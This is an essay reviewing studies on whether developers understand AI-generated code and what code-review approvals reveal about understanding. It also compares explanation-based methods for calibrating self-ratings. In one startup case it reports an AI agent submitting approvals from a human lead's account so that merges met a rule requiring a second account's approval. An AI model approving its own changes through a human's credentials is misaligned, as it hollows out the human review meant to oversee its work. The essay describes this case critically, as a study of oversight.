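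Students who reviewed the AI's changes more closely understood the code better. The seven who accepted edits file by file averaged 78 per cent on the comprehension test, compared with 62 per cent for the six who accepted edits by sending the next prompt. Both groups were very small, and the closer reviewers had also scored higher on an earlier web programming quiz. They still averaged less than the students who wrote their own code, who scored 84 per cent on average.

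### Working in an unfamiliar system

Engineers change existing systems more often than they write new ones. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to a sports-data web application of about 3,800 lines. The students added one feature without AI and another with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant built into the code editor. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the work in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 automated tests, compared with 4.2 without it.

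The students' comprehension did not improve with Copilot. They scored 52 per cent on questions about the application after working without Copilot and 48 per cent after working with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The questions included which file someone would need to change and what would happen if a piece of code were missing. With Copilot, students who passed more of the automated tests did not score reliably higher on comprehension.

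All fifteen students worked without Copilot first. By the second round, they had spent half an hour in the same application and knew what kind of questions to expect, which should have raised their scores. Qiao and colleagues argue that this makes the lack of improvement more telling. They may be right, but the students were also further into a session of almost two hours and may have been tired. No group worked through both rounds unaided, so we can't tell how much scores would have changed without Copilot. Fifteen students are also too few to rule out a moderate gain or loss.

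In a survey at the end, ten of the 15 students said that Copilot had not helped them understand the application. This agrees with the scores, but they were rating Copilot rather than their own understanding, so a student who greatly overrated her understanding in both rounds could have given the same answer. Some low scorers do seem to have known that their understanding was incomplete. One who passed eight of the automated tests but scored only 4.5 out of 15 on comprehension admitted to not fully understanding the code that went into the files. Such remarks don't establish how common this awareness was.

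In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), 21 students worked on an application with nearly 250 files. They first added a registration feature, with or without ChatGPT, and then a login feature with no outside help. After each task, they drew the relevant parts of the system and the connections between them, and answered multiple-choice questions that included "I don't know" as an option. Comprehension scores averaged 0.59 out of 1 for the students with ChatGPT and 0.62 for those without.

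Alakmeh and colleagues think that this average hides large differences, and sorted the students by how much they seemed to depend on AI.

| Group | Students | Comprehension, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-steered: let AI plan and carry out the work | 8 | 0.36 |
| Understanding-gated: planned the work, but leaned on AI to carry it out | 10 | 0.76 |
| Self-sufficient: could do all of it alone | 3 | 0.73 |

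The students also rated how confident they would be making a similar change in the same code. After the first task, the AI-steered group averaged 1.88 out of 5 and the self-sufficient group 4.67, so the students who understood the system least also had little confidence that they could change it.

This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks. The researchers sorted the students into groups partly by the same drawings, test answers and questionnaires, so some of the agreement comes from how they formed the groups. Three of the eight AI-steered students had also worked on the first task without AI, and none of the three finished it. That failure could have lowered their confidence even if they had no insight into their own understanding.

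Students in the middle group understood the system as well as the self-sufficient ones but were less confident, and most of them never got the registration feature working. Confidence seems to have tracked success at the task more closely than it tracked understanding. Success is a sensible basis for answering a question about making another change, but this pattern also suggests that a developer whose agent reliably produces working code could become more confident without understanding more.

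### Learning a library with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested what 52 participants learned about Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. They spent up to 35 minutes on two tasks with it, and a randomly chosen half had an AI chat that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

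Participants who had used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the others (InfoQ, 2026). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. On average, AI did not make participants significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. If this pattern holds more widely, a developer could understand a change well enough when reviewing it but still struggle to debug it when it fails.

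Shen and Tamkin think that much of the gap arose because participants without AI had to resolve more errors. The typical participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Some of these errors involved concepts that the quiz tested.

The participants' reports fit the scores here too. On a seven-point scale, people who had used AI reported learning less, although they found the tasks easier. Some wrote that they had been lazy or still had many gaps in their understanding. However, they answered these questions after the quiz, which had just shown them what they didn't know. Oertel and colleagues collected their ratings before any test, so those ratings are better evidence of what developers notice without prompting.

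The quiz also measured general knowledge of Trio, not understanding of a particular program. Someone may know the library well without having read the program that uses it, or may know her own program thoroughly while knowing only the few parts of the library that it needs.

AI does not always have this effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a study by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised 211 people's scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a later test they took without it. The gains were largest among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts.

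In Shen and Tamkin's study, two participants who had the AI write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86 per cent, while four who only had it write the code averaged 39 per cent. But as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out, participants chose how to use the AI, and those who ask good questions may learn more anyway. Asking for an explanation evidently isn't enough by itself. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64 per cent on the comprehension test, about the same as those who pasted in the assignment.

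### How far the self-reports can be trusted

People in these experiments had some idea of what they missed by using AI. Where a test showed that they had understood or learned less with it, they also reported understanding or learning less, on average. Outside the laboratory, most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) likewise described learning through AI as shallower than learning by reading and by trial and error, although nobody tested what they had learned.

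However, an average can fall when only a minority of developers notice a difference. In the best evidence on individuals, from Oertel and colleagues, just over half reported no difference. A team that relied on its developers to say when they understood a generated program less well would hear from only some of them, and couldn't assume that those who said nothing had understood it.

People can sense a difference between two programs without rating either correctly. In that experiment, the ratings average 4.7 out of 5 for people's own code and 4.3 for the AI's. None of the five experiments had people predict their score on the test they were about to take, so none can show whether such ratings are too high overall. They do provide fairly encouraging evidence on ranking accuracy.

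Most participants in these studies were students. Shen and Tamkin's were mostly freelance or professional programmers, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years, though Anthropic, which ran the fellowship behind the study, describes them as mostly junior. The tasks were also small. Oertel and colleagues asked for one routine at a time, which many people could keep in mind all at once, whether or not they had written it. Someone maintaining an AI-built system that has grown for months can overlook far more.

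The AI systems were also much weaker than those in use at the end of 2026. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, as did Alakmeh and colleagues. The agent in *(Im)Paired Programming* ran on GPT-4.1, and Oertel and colleagues used a small open model with its reasoning mode switched off. When they tested that model on the grade calculator beforehand, its first attempt failed all ten times. Participants given that task therefore probably had to work out what was wrong, and may have learned how the program worked by doing so.

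Oertel and colleagues note that better models could change the result in either direction. If a model gets the program right the first time, people have less to repair and may understand the code less well. But the code might also be closer to what they would have written, and so easier to follow. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than the chat assistant in their study did, because agents require less of the user.

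Self-ratings could become less accurate too, because a developer whose agent makes a large change without errors gets no warning that she has misunderstood the change. None of the five experiments varied the quality of the AI, so they did not test this prediction.

None of these studies used the rate, explain, re-rate procedure. Oertel and colleagues asked people to rate their understanding and give reasons for the rating, but not to explain how the code works. *Beyond the Prompt* includes the explaining step, but none of its instruments (a list of prompt types, a list of activities and the scoring rubrics) is a self-rating. The studies therefore don't directly measure the illusion of explanatory depth in professional developers who maintain AI-built systems.

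A study would fill this gap if it used the procedure on a module that developers wrote and a similar one that a coding agent built, and also tested the developers on the code. Without a test, a larger fall in their ratings for the agent's module could mean either that they had overrated their understanding of it more at first or that they had lost more confidence in code they didn't write.

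## What a sign-off shows about understanding

Teams rarely ask developers to rate their understanding of a change. They ask somebody to approve it, and managers, auditors and colleagues may later take the approval as evidence that the approver understood it. The case against reading approvals this way has three premises:

1. A signature is evidence of understanding only if people who do not understand a change are less likely to sign.
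2. They will be less likely to sign only if they notice the gap in their understanding and act on it.
3. Noticing the gap usually takes an attempt to explain the change or a test, and approval requires neither.

If all three are true, a signature is weak evidence that the signer understands the change, and it is weaker the more often people sign changes they don't understand.

### How far one signature moves the odds

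Suppose 200 engineers each review a change, and 100 of them understand the change they review. Of those 100, 95 sign off, as do 80 of the 100 who do not understand. Of the 175 engineers who sign, 95 understand the change, or 54 per cent. A signature therefore raises the probability that an engineer understood the change from 50 to 54 per cent.

The calculation is easier to reuse in terms of odds:

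odds after signing = odds before × (share of those who understand who sign / share of those who do not who sign)

In this example, a signature raises the odds that an engineer understands from 1 to 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. The size of the change depends only on the ratio between the share of engineers who sign among those who understand and the share among those who don't. If only 20 of the engineers who don't understand had signed, 95 of the 115 signatures, or 83 per cent, would come from engineers who do.

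Refusals are more informative than sign-offs in this example. Of the 25 engineers who refuse, 20 don't understand the change. But a team can't learn much from refusals if they are rare.

A signature could even be slight evidence that an engineer doesn't understand the change. Engineers who understand a change are more likely to spot a fault in it, so they may refuse to sign more often. If 25 of the 100 who understand found a fault and refused, the other 75 would sign, along with the 80 who don't understand, and only 48 per cent of the signatures would come from engineers who understand the change.

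It also matters who may sign. If a team lets only the maintainers of a program approve changes to it, and 80 per cent of them understand a typical change, then 83 per cent of those who sign will understand it. Nearly all of that high figure comes from the choice of signers, since the act of signing adds only three percentage points.

These percentages are invented. To measure them, a researcher would have to test how well reviewers understood both the changes they approved and the changes they rejected. Studies of code review mostly count approvals and comments instead.

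### Whether signers notice the gap

People sometimes notice a gap in their understanding without having to give an explanation or take a test. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, some participants noticed before any test that they understood the AI's code less well. But they had been asked to rate their understanding, which doesn't happen in code review, and many others still reported no difference.

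Doing the work oneself doesn't guarantee a sound judgement of it either. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found a similar problem with judgements of working speed (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. Afterwards they believed that AI had cut their time by about 20 per cent, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with it.

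That finding of a slowdown is out of date. In a February 2026 update, METR said that developers were probably faster with newer tools, but it could no longer measure the effect reliably because many developers did not want to work without AI. The relevant finding is the misjudgement, which concerned time, not understanding. It shows only that people can finish a task and still be wrong about something they were in a good position to observe.

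People who approve changes often have more authority than people who write them, but there is only weak evidence that authority makes gaps in understanding harder to notice. In the first of three studies by Körner and colleagues, participants who imagined having power lowered their ratings of how well they understood devices from 2.61 to 2.10 on a seven-point scale after explaining them. Participants who imagined lacking power lowered theirs from 2.53 to 2.33. The two later studies found no reliable effect of power. Pooled over all three studies, the correlation between power and the size of the drop was 0.07, with a plausible range from −0.01 to 0.16. The drop itself, also expressed as a correlation, was 0.36.

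Power did seem to affect confidence about procedures. Trained judges rated how well participants described tasks such as tying a tie. Powerful participants had rated themselves about half a point higher than the judges did, while powerless participants' ratings roughly matched the judges'. So a senior engineer might be too sure that she can undo a bad change, yet be no worse than others at judging whether she understands it. This is a guess, since nearly all the participants in that study were students imagining a flat-share.

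### Signing in spite of the gap

An engineer can approve a change she knows she doesn't understand. She has judged her understanding correctly and accepted the risk, so she is not under an illusion.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, mostly articles by working developers, about losing track of what AI-assisted software does. One developer describes "approving diffs you haven't fully read" (a diff shows the lines that changed). Somebody who does this presumably knows that she hasn't read them fully. Another developer says this happens because accepting code takes no effort, while understanding it does, and deadlines favour speed.

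Other sources in the same review describe people who don't notice gaps in their understanding. The code works and the tests pass, so the gap becomes apparent only when somebody has to change the code or deal with a failure. People can also mistake tidy code for code they understand. Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately give no frequencies, because people who write articles about AI don't represent developers in general. The review therefore shows that some people notice the gap and others don't, but not which is more common.

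*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a 90-minute discussion with 22 software practitioners and academics. One participant was willing to accept things without fully understanding them if the damage a failure could do, its "blast radius", was limited. Another saw no loss of responsibility in not knowing how a component worked inside, provided that it was contained and its behaviour could be measured from outside. Others insisted on understanding every decision, and the group did not reach agreement.

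Van Heesch and colleagues also describe what they call fly-by approval. When an agent asks for confirmation often enough, people start to click without thinking, as they do with cookie banners. They haven't overrated their understanding or weighed a risk, because they haven't made a judgement. The idea is an interpretation of the discussion, which included no measurement of how often this happens.

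Engineers who sign off on a change they don't understand may have failed to notice the gap in their understanding, or they may have noticed it and signed anyway. The two problems call for different remedies. In each of two invented teams, 80 out of 100 people who don't understand a change sign it, including everyone who fails to notice the gap.

| Of 100 people who do not understand the change | Team A | Team B |
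|---|---|---|
| Do not notice, and sign | 70 | 30 |
| Notice, and sign anyway | 10 | 50 |
| Notice, and refuse | 20 | 20 |
| Would sign if everyone noticed | 33 | 71 |

The last row assumes that people newly made to notice that they don't understand would behave like those who already notice. In Team A, a third of those who notice sign anyway, so making everyone notice would cut the signatures from people who don't understand from 80 to 33. If 95 of every 100 people who understand still signed, the chance that a signer understands the change would rise from 54 to 74 per cent. In Team B, it would rise only to 57 per cent, because most people there who don't understand already know it and sign anyway. Asking them to explain the change would tell them little.

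A team could find out which case it resembles by asking approvers, before they sign, whether they could explain how the change works. Approvers who say no and sign have accepted a risk, while those who say yes but can't explain the change when asked had an illusion of understanding.

To accept a risk sensibly, people need some idea of its size, and they can be wrong about that too. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which promotes the company's automated reviewer, describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly. It would have broken authentication, the step that checks who is logging in. Anyone who approved it because they thought little could go wrong would have misjudged what depended on that line. In the engineer's training program, the line that divides by four looks just as harmless, but a mistake in it would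 distort every adjustment the program makes.

### What happens before an approval

Most of the evidence on how people review AI-written changes comes from public repositories, where developers propose changes as pull requests and others can comment before somebody merges them. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents. About 61 per cent had no recorded review, AI agents alone had reviewed another 23 per cent, and people had visibly taken part in reviewing the remaining 16 per cent. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 50.2 per cent of agents' pull requests drew no review comments, compared with 37.9 per cent of people's.

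A missing comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a maintainer can read a change closely, find nothing wrong and merge it without comment. Zhong and colleagues' *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which analysed 278,790 review conversations, found that human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review with AI-written code. Perhaps fewer AI-written changes get any discussion, but those that do take longer to settle. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers scrutinised the AI-written code more closely, or just that the code was worse.

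Reviewers also approve more and comment less as they get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in 2025. Approvals made up 30.1 per cent of the first half of their reviews and 36.8 per cent of the second half. Comments on particular lines fell from about 1.0 per review in the earliest tenth to 0.8 in the latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

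Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely cause, mainly because the reviewers who approved more over time also commented less. This isn't convincing by itself, because reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the agents' code got better. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality and that the agents were updated during the year. The finding is a reason to watch approval rates, but it doesn't establish that reviewers understood less of what they approved.

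Sometimes the record doesn't even establish that a person made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Bashi, 2026) examines the records of a London startup where Bashi is the technical lead and directs many coding agents at once. From 3 October 2026, a change could be merged into the main version of the company's code only if an account other than its author's had approved it. Excluding routine automated updates, all 263 merges over the next two weeks met this rule. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was one that an AI agent had submitted from Bashi's account.

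Bashi decided on some of these changes and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which. Nobody can now say who decided on each of the 71 changes, so we cannot identify the approver whose understanding is in question. The missing record does not mean that nobody looked at the changes.

The startup's two other engineers approved the remaining 192. When asked whether they read and understood every line of agent-built changes, they rated their agreement at 3 and 4 out of 5. One of them has AI agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings and decides whether to approve the change. A written review is therefore not much better evidence of understanding than an approval with no comment. One of the engineers once approved eight connected changes within ten minutes, each with a written review of several hundred characters.

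Both engineers thought their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff. In one case, the engineer ran a new test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automated check had passed. Reviewers learn from this kind of testing, which the approval rule allowed but did not require. Bashi acknowledges the limits of these answers, which come from two people reporting to their own manager.

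### Signing as taking responsibility

Many engineers would object that an approval names the person who answers for the change and was never meant to certify understanding. The participants in van Heesch and colleagues' discussion agreed strongly that a human must be accountable, and one said that nobody should ever get to say "the AI did it". Osmani (2026) argues similarly in *The Code Nobody Reads* that developers need not read all the code, but that every change needs somebody who "owns the decision" to ship it.

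According to the technical publisher O'Reilly, Cat Wu of the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, said that the company's engineers must still understand every line an agent writes, though only "for now". Wu cited security holes that nobody knows about and the need to respond quickly when something fails.

Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) report in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team instead aims for the least human review time that doesn't increase failures or the number of changes it has to undo. One of their headings is "You land it, you own it". According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes about 90 per cent of the product's code, and the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. Willison (2026) reports in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that a single agent,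 Claude Tag, was landing 65 per cent of the team's product-engineering changes by July.

These statements don't strictly conflict. Each engineer could understand every line she approves while nobody understands the whole, and Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* still calls for human experts to review security-sensitive code. But an engineer's approval would mean something different under each statement. The statements also come from people who make and sell the tool, and they don't show how carefully its engineers read the code.

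Open-source projects have had to write down what they expect of contributors, because strangers send them code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that their policies generally allow AI help but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. According to Huxiu's Chinese-language news report *Anthropic通过Marlin项目用1000名软件工程师训练Claude Code提升代码质量* (2026), the Linux kernel project wants a person to review AI-assisted code, take responsibility for it and sign it, while the Zig programming language project bans such code.

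The policy of LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler software, comes closer to requiring understanding. Contributors are expected to read what the AI wrote before they ask anyone else to, and to be able to answer questions about it during review. The questions are the more useful part, because a contributor may find that she can't answer them. If she only had to promise that she had reviewed the code, that promise would have the same weakness as her sign-off.

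Responsibility could still make signatures more informative, because people who expect to be blamed may refuse more often. But the threat of blame only deters people who know that they don't understand. It would therefore help much more in Team B, where most people who don't understand know that they don't, than in Team A.

People also need some control over the work they are responsible for. Melo (2026) warns in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* that an agent can spread a task over more steps than a developer can realistically check. The developer then becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the nearest human who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails. A company can use a signature in that situation to assign blame, but the person who signed may have had no real chance to prevent the failure.

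### Engineers do not understand their compilers either

Engineers have always relied on things they don't understand. A compiler translates their code into processor instructions, and few of them could explain how it works or recognise its output. Tavantzis and colleagues make a similar point about libraries and copied code. On this view, approving an agent's change without understanding how the change works is nothing new.

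The comparison is partly fair, because functional understanding is often enough and a team that demanded more for every component would finish very little. But engineers have reasons to trust a compiler that they don't have for a new change. Thousands of other people use the same compiler and report its faults. It translates from a language with defined rules, so whether the translation is correct is a matter of fact. The engineer also knows what her program is supposed to do, and the compiler's job is to preserve that.

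An agent's change is new each time, and the engineer may be the first person to rely on it. The agent also works from instructions in ordinary English, which leave much unsaid. When she asked it to stop the program running out of memory, she didn't say whether each small batch or each word should count equally. The agent had to choose, and if she trusts it as she trusts the compiler, she won't find out whether it chose well.

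Nobody takes an engineer's use of a compiler as evidence that she understands compilers. If approving an agent's work is similar, the approval isn't evidence of understanding either. Anyone who uses this comparison to defend signing without understanding accepts that people do it.

### Code that is correct but not understood

A broader objection is that understanding may not matter if correctness can be checked directly. Mathematics offers the clearest case. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

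The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three yes-or-no variables. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices. The hypothesis held that no method can do fundamentally better than trying them all, in the sense that every method needs at least about 2 to the power δ*n* steps on the hardest lists, for some fixed number δ greater than zero. Refuting it requires showing that for every such δ, however small, some method is faster.

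The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. A person can therefore know that the hypothesis is false without understanding how the algorithm works, and this knowledge is at least as secure as what a human referee would gain by reading the proof.

Somebody still has to understand what the computer checked. If the definitions had let a method do unlimited work in a single "step", the proof could have been flawless and still established nothing interesting. But definitions are much shorter than proofs, and many experts can read them independently, so only a small part of the work still requires understanding.

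The engineer has weaker evidence, a set of passing tests that cover only the cases somebody thought to include. Even with a proof, she would have to specify what the program should do. If she is wrong about when batch averages can be averaged, she might write that mistake into the specification, and the computer would then confirm that the program matches the faulty specification. If she instead specified that the result must match that of one large batch, the proof would rule out this mistake, even if she could not follow any of the code.

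Her signature should then certify the specification instead. That requires functional understanding, which a colleague could check by asking her which results the specification rules out.

People also want understanding for reasons other than correctness. Researchers posted simpler proofs of the refutation within days, although its truth was no longer in doubt. A software team may have more practical reasons. Storey points out in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) that code can work and even be well designed while the team has lost track of how it works and why it was built that way. A developer in Tavantzis and colleagues' review contrasts a ten-minute repair by somebody who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. The figures are illustrative, and a capable agent might now do the investigation itself. A team that relies on the agent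 for this may not need an approver who understands the code, but if it is counting on the approver's understanding, it can't tell from the signature whether the approver has it.

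## Asking for an explanation instead of a rating

Approvers can sign off on a change without explaining it. A team could ask them to rate their understanding, but the ratings may be too high. It could first have them write an explanation, give their reasons, or briefly consider whether they could explain the change. All three tasks lower people's ratings, though the size of the effect and the effort required differ. Researchers have less often checked whether the lower ratings are more accurate.

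### Writing out the mechanism

The most demanding of these formats is the written explanation from the standard experiment, in which people describe every step and how it causes the next. Wilson and Marsh (2023), in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, investigated which features of an explanation make its writer lower her rating. They had 51 undergraduates rate their understanding of ten devices and explain five of them, rating each again right after explaining it. The students then judged how complete and how accurate their explanations had been, both overall and separately for the big parts and the small details.

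Students' average rating of their own understanding fell from 4.23 to 3.54. Ratings fell more when students thought their explanation was incomplete, especially if they thought it lacked big, important parts. For every ten percentage points more complete a student judged their explanation to be, their rating fell about 0.23 points less on average. Missing small details made no detectable difference, and neither did how accurate students thought they had been.

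If people judge their understanding by how complete their explanation is, writing one won't reveal the error to an engineer whose account of her program is complete but wrong. The evidence that people judge this way is limited, because students who thought their explanations complete mostly thought them accurate too (the correlation was 0.65), and a sample of 51 is too small to separate the two well. But on average, students thought that 59 per cent of what they had written was accurate and that they had covered only 43 per cent of what there was to say. Wilson and Marsh suggest that people may tend to believe whatever they have just written.

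More causal links also went with a smaller fall, as in Wilson and Marsh's later experiment. The researchers counted links whether or not they were correct, and nobody marked the explanations for accuracy. The count therefore measures how much of a causal story a student could tell, even if the story was wrong.

The average also doesn't show how many students raised or lowered their ratings. For car ignition systems, 57 per cent of students lowered their rating and only 4 per cent raised it. For flush toilets, 39 per cent lowered it and 31 per cent raised it, and the drop in the average was not statistically significant. Some students may have found while writing that they knew more about toilets than they had thought. If so, explaining could have made the ratings much more accurate while barely lowering the average.

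The main drawback of asking for an explanation is the time it takes to write and read. Research on explanation as a study method suggests that its benefits may disappear when students who don't explain get the same amount of time for extra practice. It would therefore be fairer for a team to compare ten minutes of explaining with ten more minutes of reading or running the code.

### Reasons instead of mechanisms

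Asking an approver why a change should go in is quicker than asking how it works. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) compared these two kinds of request in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, using political policies instead of devices. In their first experiment, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and then explained how two of them work. After they gave their explanations, their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

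In the second experiment, 47 people were asked to explain how policies work and 65 were asked to list their reasons for supporting or opposing them. Ratings fell in both groups, but by less in the group asked for reasons, where the small fall came from people who couldn't think of any. Fernbach and colleagues note that a reason can rest on a value, hearsay or a general principle, none of which requires much knowledge of the policy. An engineer can similarly write that the change stops the crash, that the tests pass and that the agent has been reliable. These are good reasons to approve the change, but she can give them all without knowing how the four small batches become one adjustment.

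The paper is better known for its claim about politics. People who explained a policy took more moderate positions on it afterwards. Their average distance from the middle of the scale fell from 1.41 to 1.28 points. In a third experiment, people with strong views were less likely to donate a 20-cent bonus to an advocacy group after explaining a policy than after giving reasons for their position.

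Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, could not reproduce the political effects. They repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and then 405 people, and the donation experiment once, with 343. Participants again reported understanding the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions did not become more moderate.

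FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed replications of the original paper, this one and a 2023 paper by Walker and colleagues. "Failed" is fair for the political claim, but readers who see only that label could wrongly conclude that the fall in felt understanding didn't replicate either.

The replications should worry a team that hopes explanations will change what approvers do, because people can admit to understanding something less well and still keep their position on it. An engineer might lower her rating from 6 to 4 and approve the change anyway. Asking for reasons might make this more likely, because Crawford and Ruscio did confirm an older finding that people who justify a belief come to hold it more strongly. Approving code isn't much like holding a political view, though, and an engineer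 is usually less personally invested in the answer.

Crawford and Ruscio conclude that explaining makes people recognise their ignorance, which goes slightly beyond the evidence. Fernbach and colleagues did not test what participants knew about the policies, and repeating their experiments with more people does not supply that test. They also began by asking people how well they understood the *impact* of a policy, so some participants may have first rated their understanding of what it does and only later their understanding of how it works.

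### Thinking about whether one could explain

Approvers might not need to write an explanation. In *Reflecting on explanatory ability* (2016), Johnson, Murphy and Messer report that people overestimated their understanding less when, just before rating it, they reflected on how well they could explain the subject. Reflecting reduced overestimation nearly as much as writing a full explanation, and took a twentieth of the time. At that ratio, if an explanation takes five minutes to write, reflecting would take 15 seconds.

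Reflecting can replace writing an explanation only for complex objects. Wilson and Marsh describe an experiment in which Johnson and colleagues compared simple objects, such as Velcro and reading glasses, with complex ones, such as vacuum cleaners and computer mice. Writing explanations lowered people's ratings by about the same amount for both kinds of object, but reflecting without writing lowered them significantly more for the complex ones.

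Johnson and colleagues think reflecting works largely because people quickly judge how complicated the object's causes are. They also tested whether people were becoming more cautious about everything, or were silently composing the whole explanation, and rejected both.

If they are right, a rating made after reflection may depend more on how complicated the program is than on how well the engineer understands it. Two engineers who stop to think about a complicated program will both be reminded that it is complicated, even if one maintains it every day and the other has barely opened it. Both might lower their ratings, but the team would be no better at deciding which of them to call. An engineer might also rank her own systems by how complicated they look, and so rate a simple script she has never read above a complicated program she knows well. Reflection would help least with changes that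 look simple, such as the line that divides the summed results by four.

It may also work badly straight after someone has read an AI's explanation. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions. Some first asked a custom version of ChatGPT, whose answers the experimenters controlled, and its explanations increased the illusion. An engineer who has just read the agent's summary of its own change is in much the same position, and may find it easy to imagine writing something similar. She would learn more by thinking about her own explanation before reading the agent's.

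### Waiting, and explaining to someone who asks questions

Another remedy is to wait before asking for the explanation. An engineer who read a summary a minute ago still remembers its sentences and can easily mistake that for knowing the mechanism. By the next morning, she has to reconstruct how the mechanism works.

Psychologists have studied this by asking readers to summarise a text some time after reading it and then judge how well they understood it. The delay has generally made those judgements more accurate. But an experiment with two obscure texts found no improvement for either, possibly because it measured accuracy within each text, while other research compares judgements across several texts. An engineer who approves a single change is also judging the parts of one thing, so this experiment may be closer to her case.

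Waiting takes little effort but delays the merge. A team could instead ask for the explanation a day after merging. That would be too late to affect the approval, but it would still help the team find out who could repair the program.

Wilson's students' ratings recovered slightly in the week after the first session, and the recovery was larger among those who had thought their explanations less complete. Between the sessions, 22 of the 133 students said they had looked up one or more of the devices. Wilson excluded those ratings because the students might have learned something, but for a team, looking it up would be the best outcome. The experiment had no group that only rated the devices, so it can't show how many students would have looked them up without having tried to explain any.

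A listener could catch gaps that a writer skips. Suppose the engineer says that the program "combines" the four results, and a colleague asks what it does with them after that. She then has to explain a step that she might have left out of a written account. Direct evidence on such conversations is hard to find. Research on learning by explaining often has people explain to an imaginary student, who can't ask questions. The diagnostic question in the 2002 procedure is closer to a colleague's question, but everyone who explains the same device gets the same one, while a colleague can choose a question after hearing the explanation.

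Follow-up questions might also lower ratings too far. Krüger and Hebig questioned developers for at least an hour, and by the end the developers underrated what they knew, on average. Any engineer will eventually reach a question she can't answer if the listener keeps asking, and she may then underestimate how much she understands.

### Lower ratings and better ones

Self-ratings can fall too far. If the students in Wilson and Marsh's 2023 experiment had overrated themselves by only 0.2 points, the fall of 0.69 would have left them underrating themselves by 0.49. Also, if everyone's rating falls by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change.

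To put engineers in a more accurate order, a format has to make those ranked too high lower their ratings more than the others. Suppose one engineer rates herself 6 and another rates himself 5, but he understands the program better. Her rating has to fall by over a point more than his to correct the order. Average falls are typically between a third and three quarters of a point, so the format would have to affect the two engineers very differently. It could, since about a third of the students raised their ratings for toilets while others lowered theirs, but the average fall doesn't show whether the order improved.

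Only an independent score of understanding can show whether explaining makes people's ratings rank them more accurately. The experiments by Fernbach and colleagues and by Wilson and Marsh had no such score. Meyers had ChatGPT's marks, and ratings fell more among people who had overrated themselves more, as they would have to if the ranking improved. Part of that pattern may arise, however, because the first rating is used to calculate both the overrating and the fall. Krüger and Hebig also had scores, but found no reliable relation between them and the developers' ratings.

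Researchers have measured both kinds of accuracy in reading, because they can test readers on the text. Bugg and McDaniel (2012) had people study four passages. Some made up and answered questions about the concepts in the passages, some did the same for details, and others only reread the passages. Everyone then judged how well they had learned the material and took a test.

Compared with rereading, asking oneself conceptual questions improved memory for concepts and brought people's judgements closer to their scores. It did not help them judge which material they had learned better. Questions about details brought no benefit. The closer match between judgements and scores doesn't prove that people became more modest, because they had also learned more, and a higher score narrows the gap even if the judgement stays the same.

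Writing an explanation has made students' ratings of their own understanding more accurate. In two experiments, college students read five texts, rated how well they understood each one, and then took tests on them. Some explained the texts after reading them, while others only expected to. The ratings of students who explained the texts followed their test results more closely than the ratings of those who only expected to, or of a control group.

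Perhaps someone explaining a process from beginning to end has to address the parts they don't know, which people can avoid when they choose their own questions. The results also give a team some reason to prefer a written explanation to a moment's reflection, since expecting to explain was not enough.

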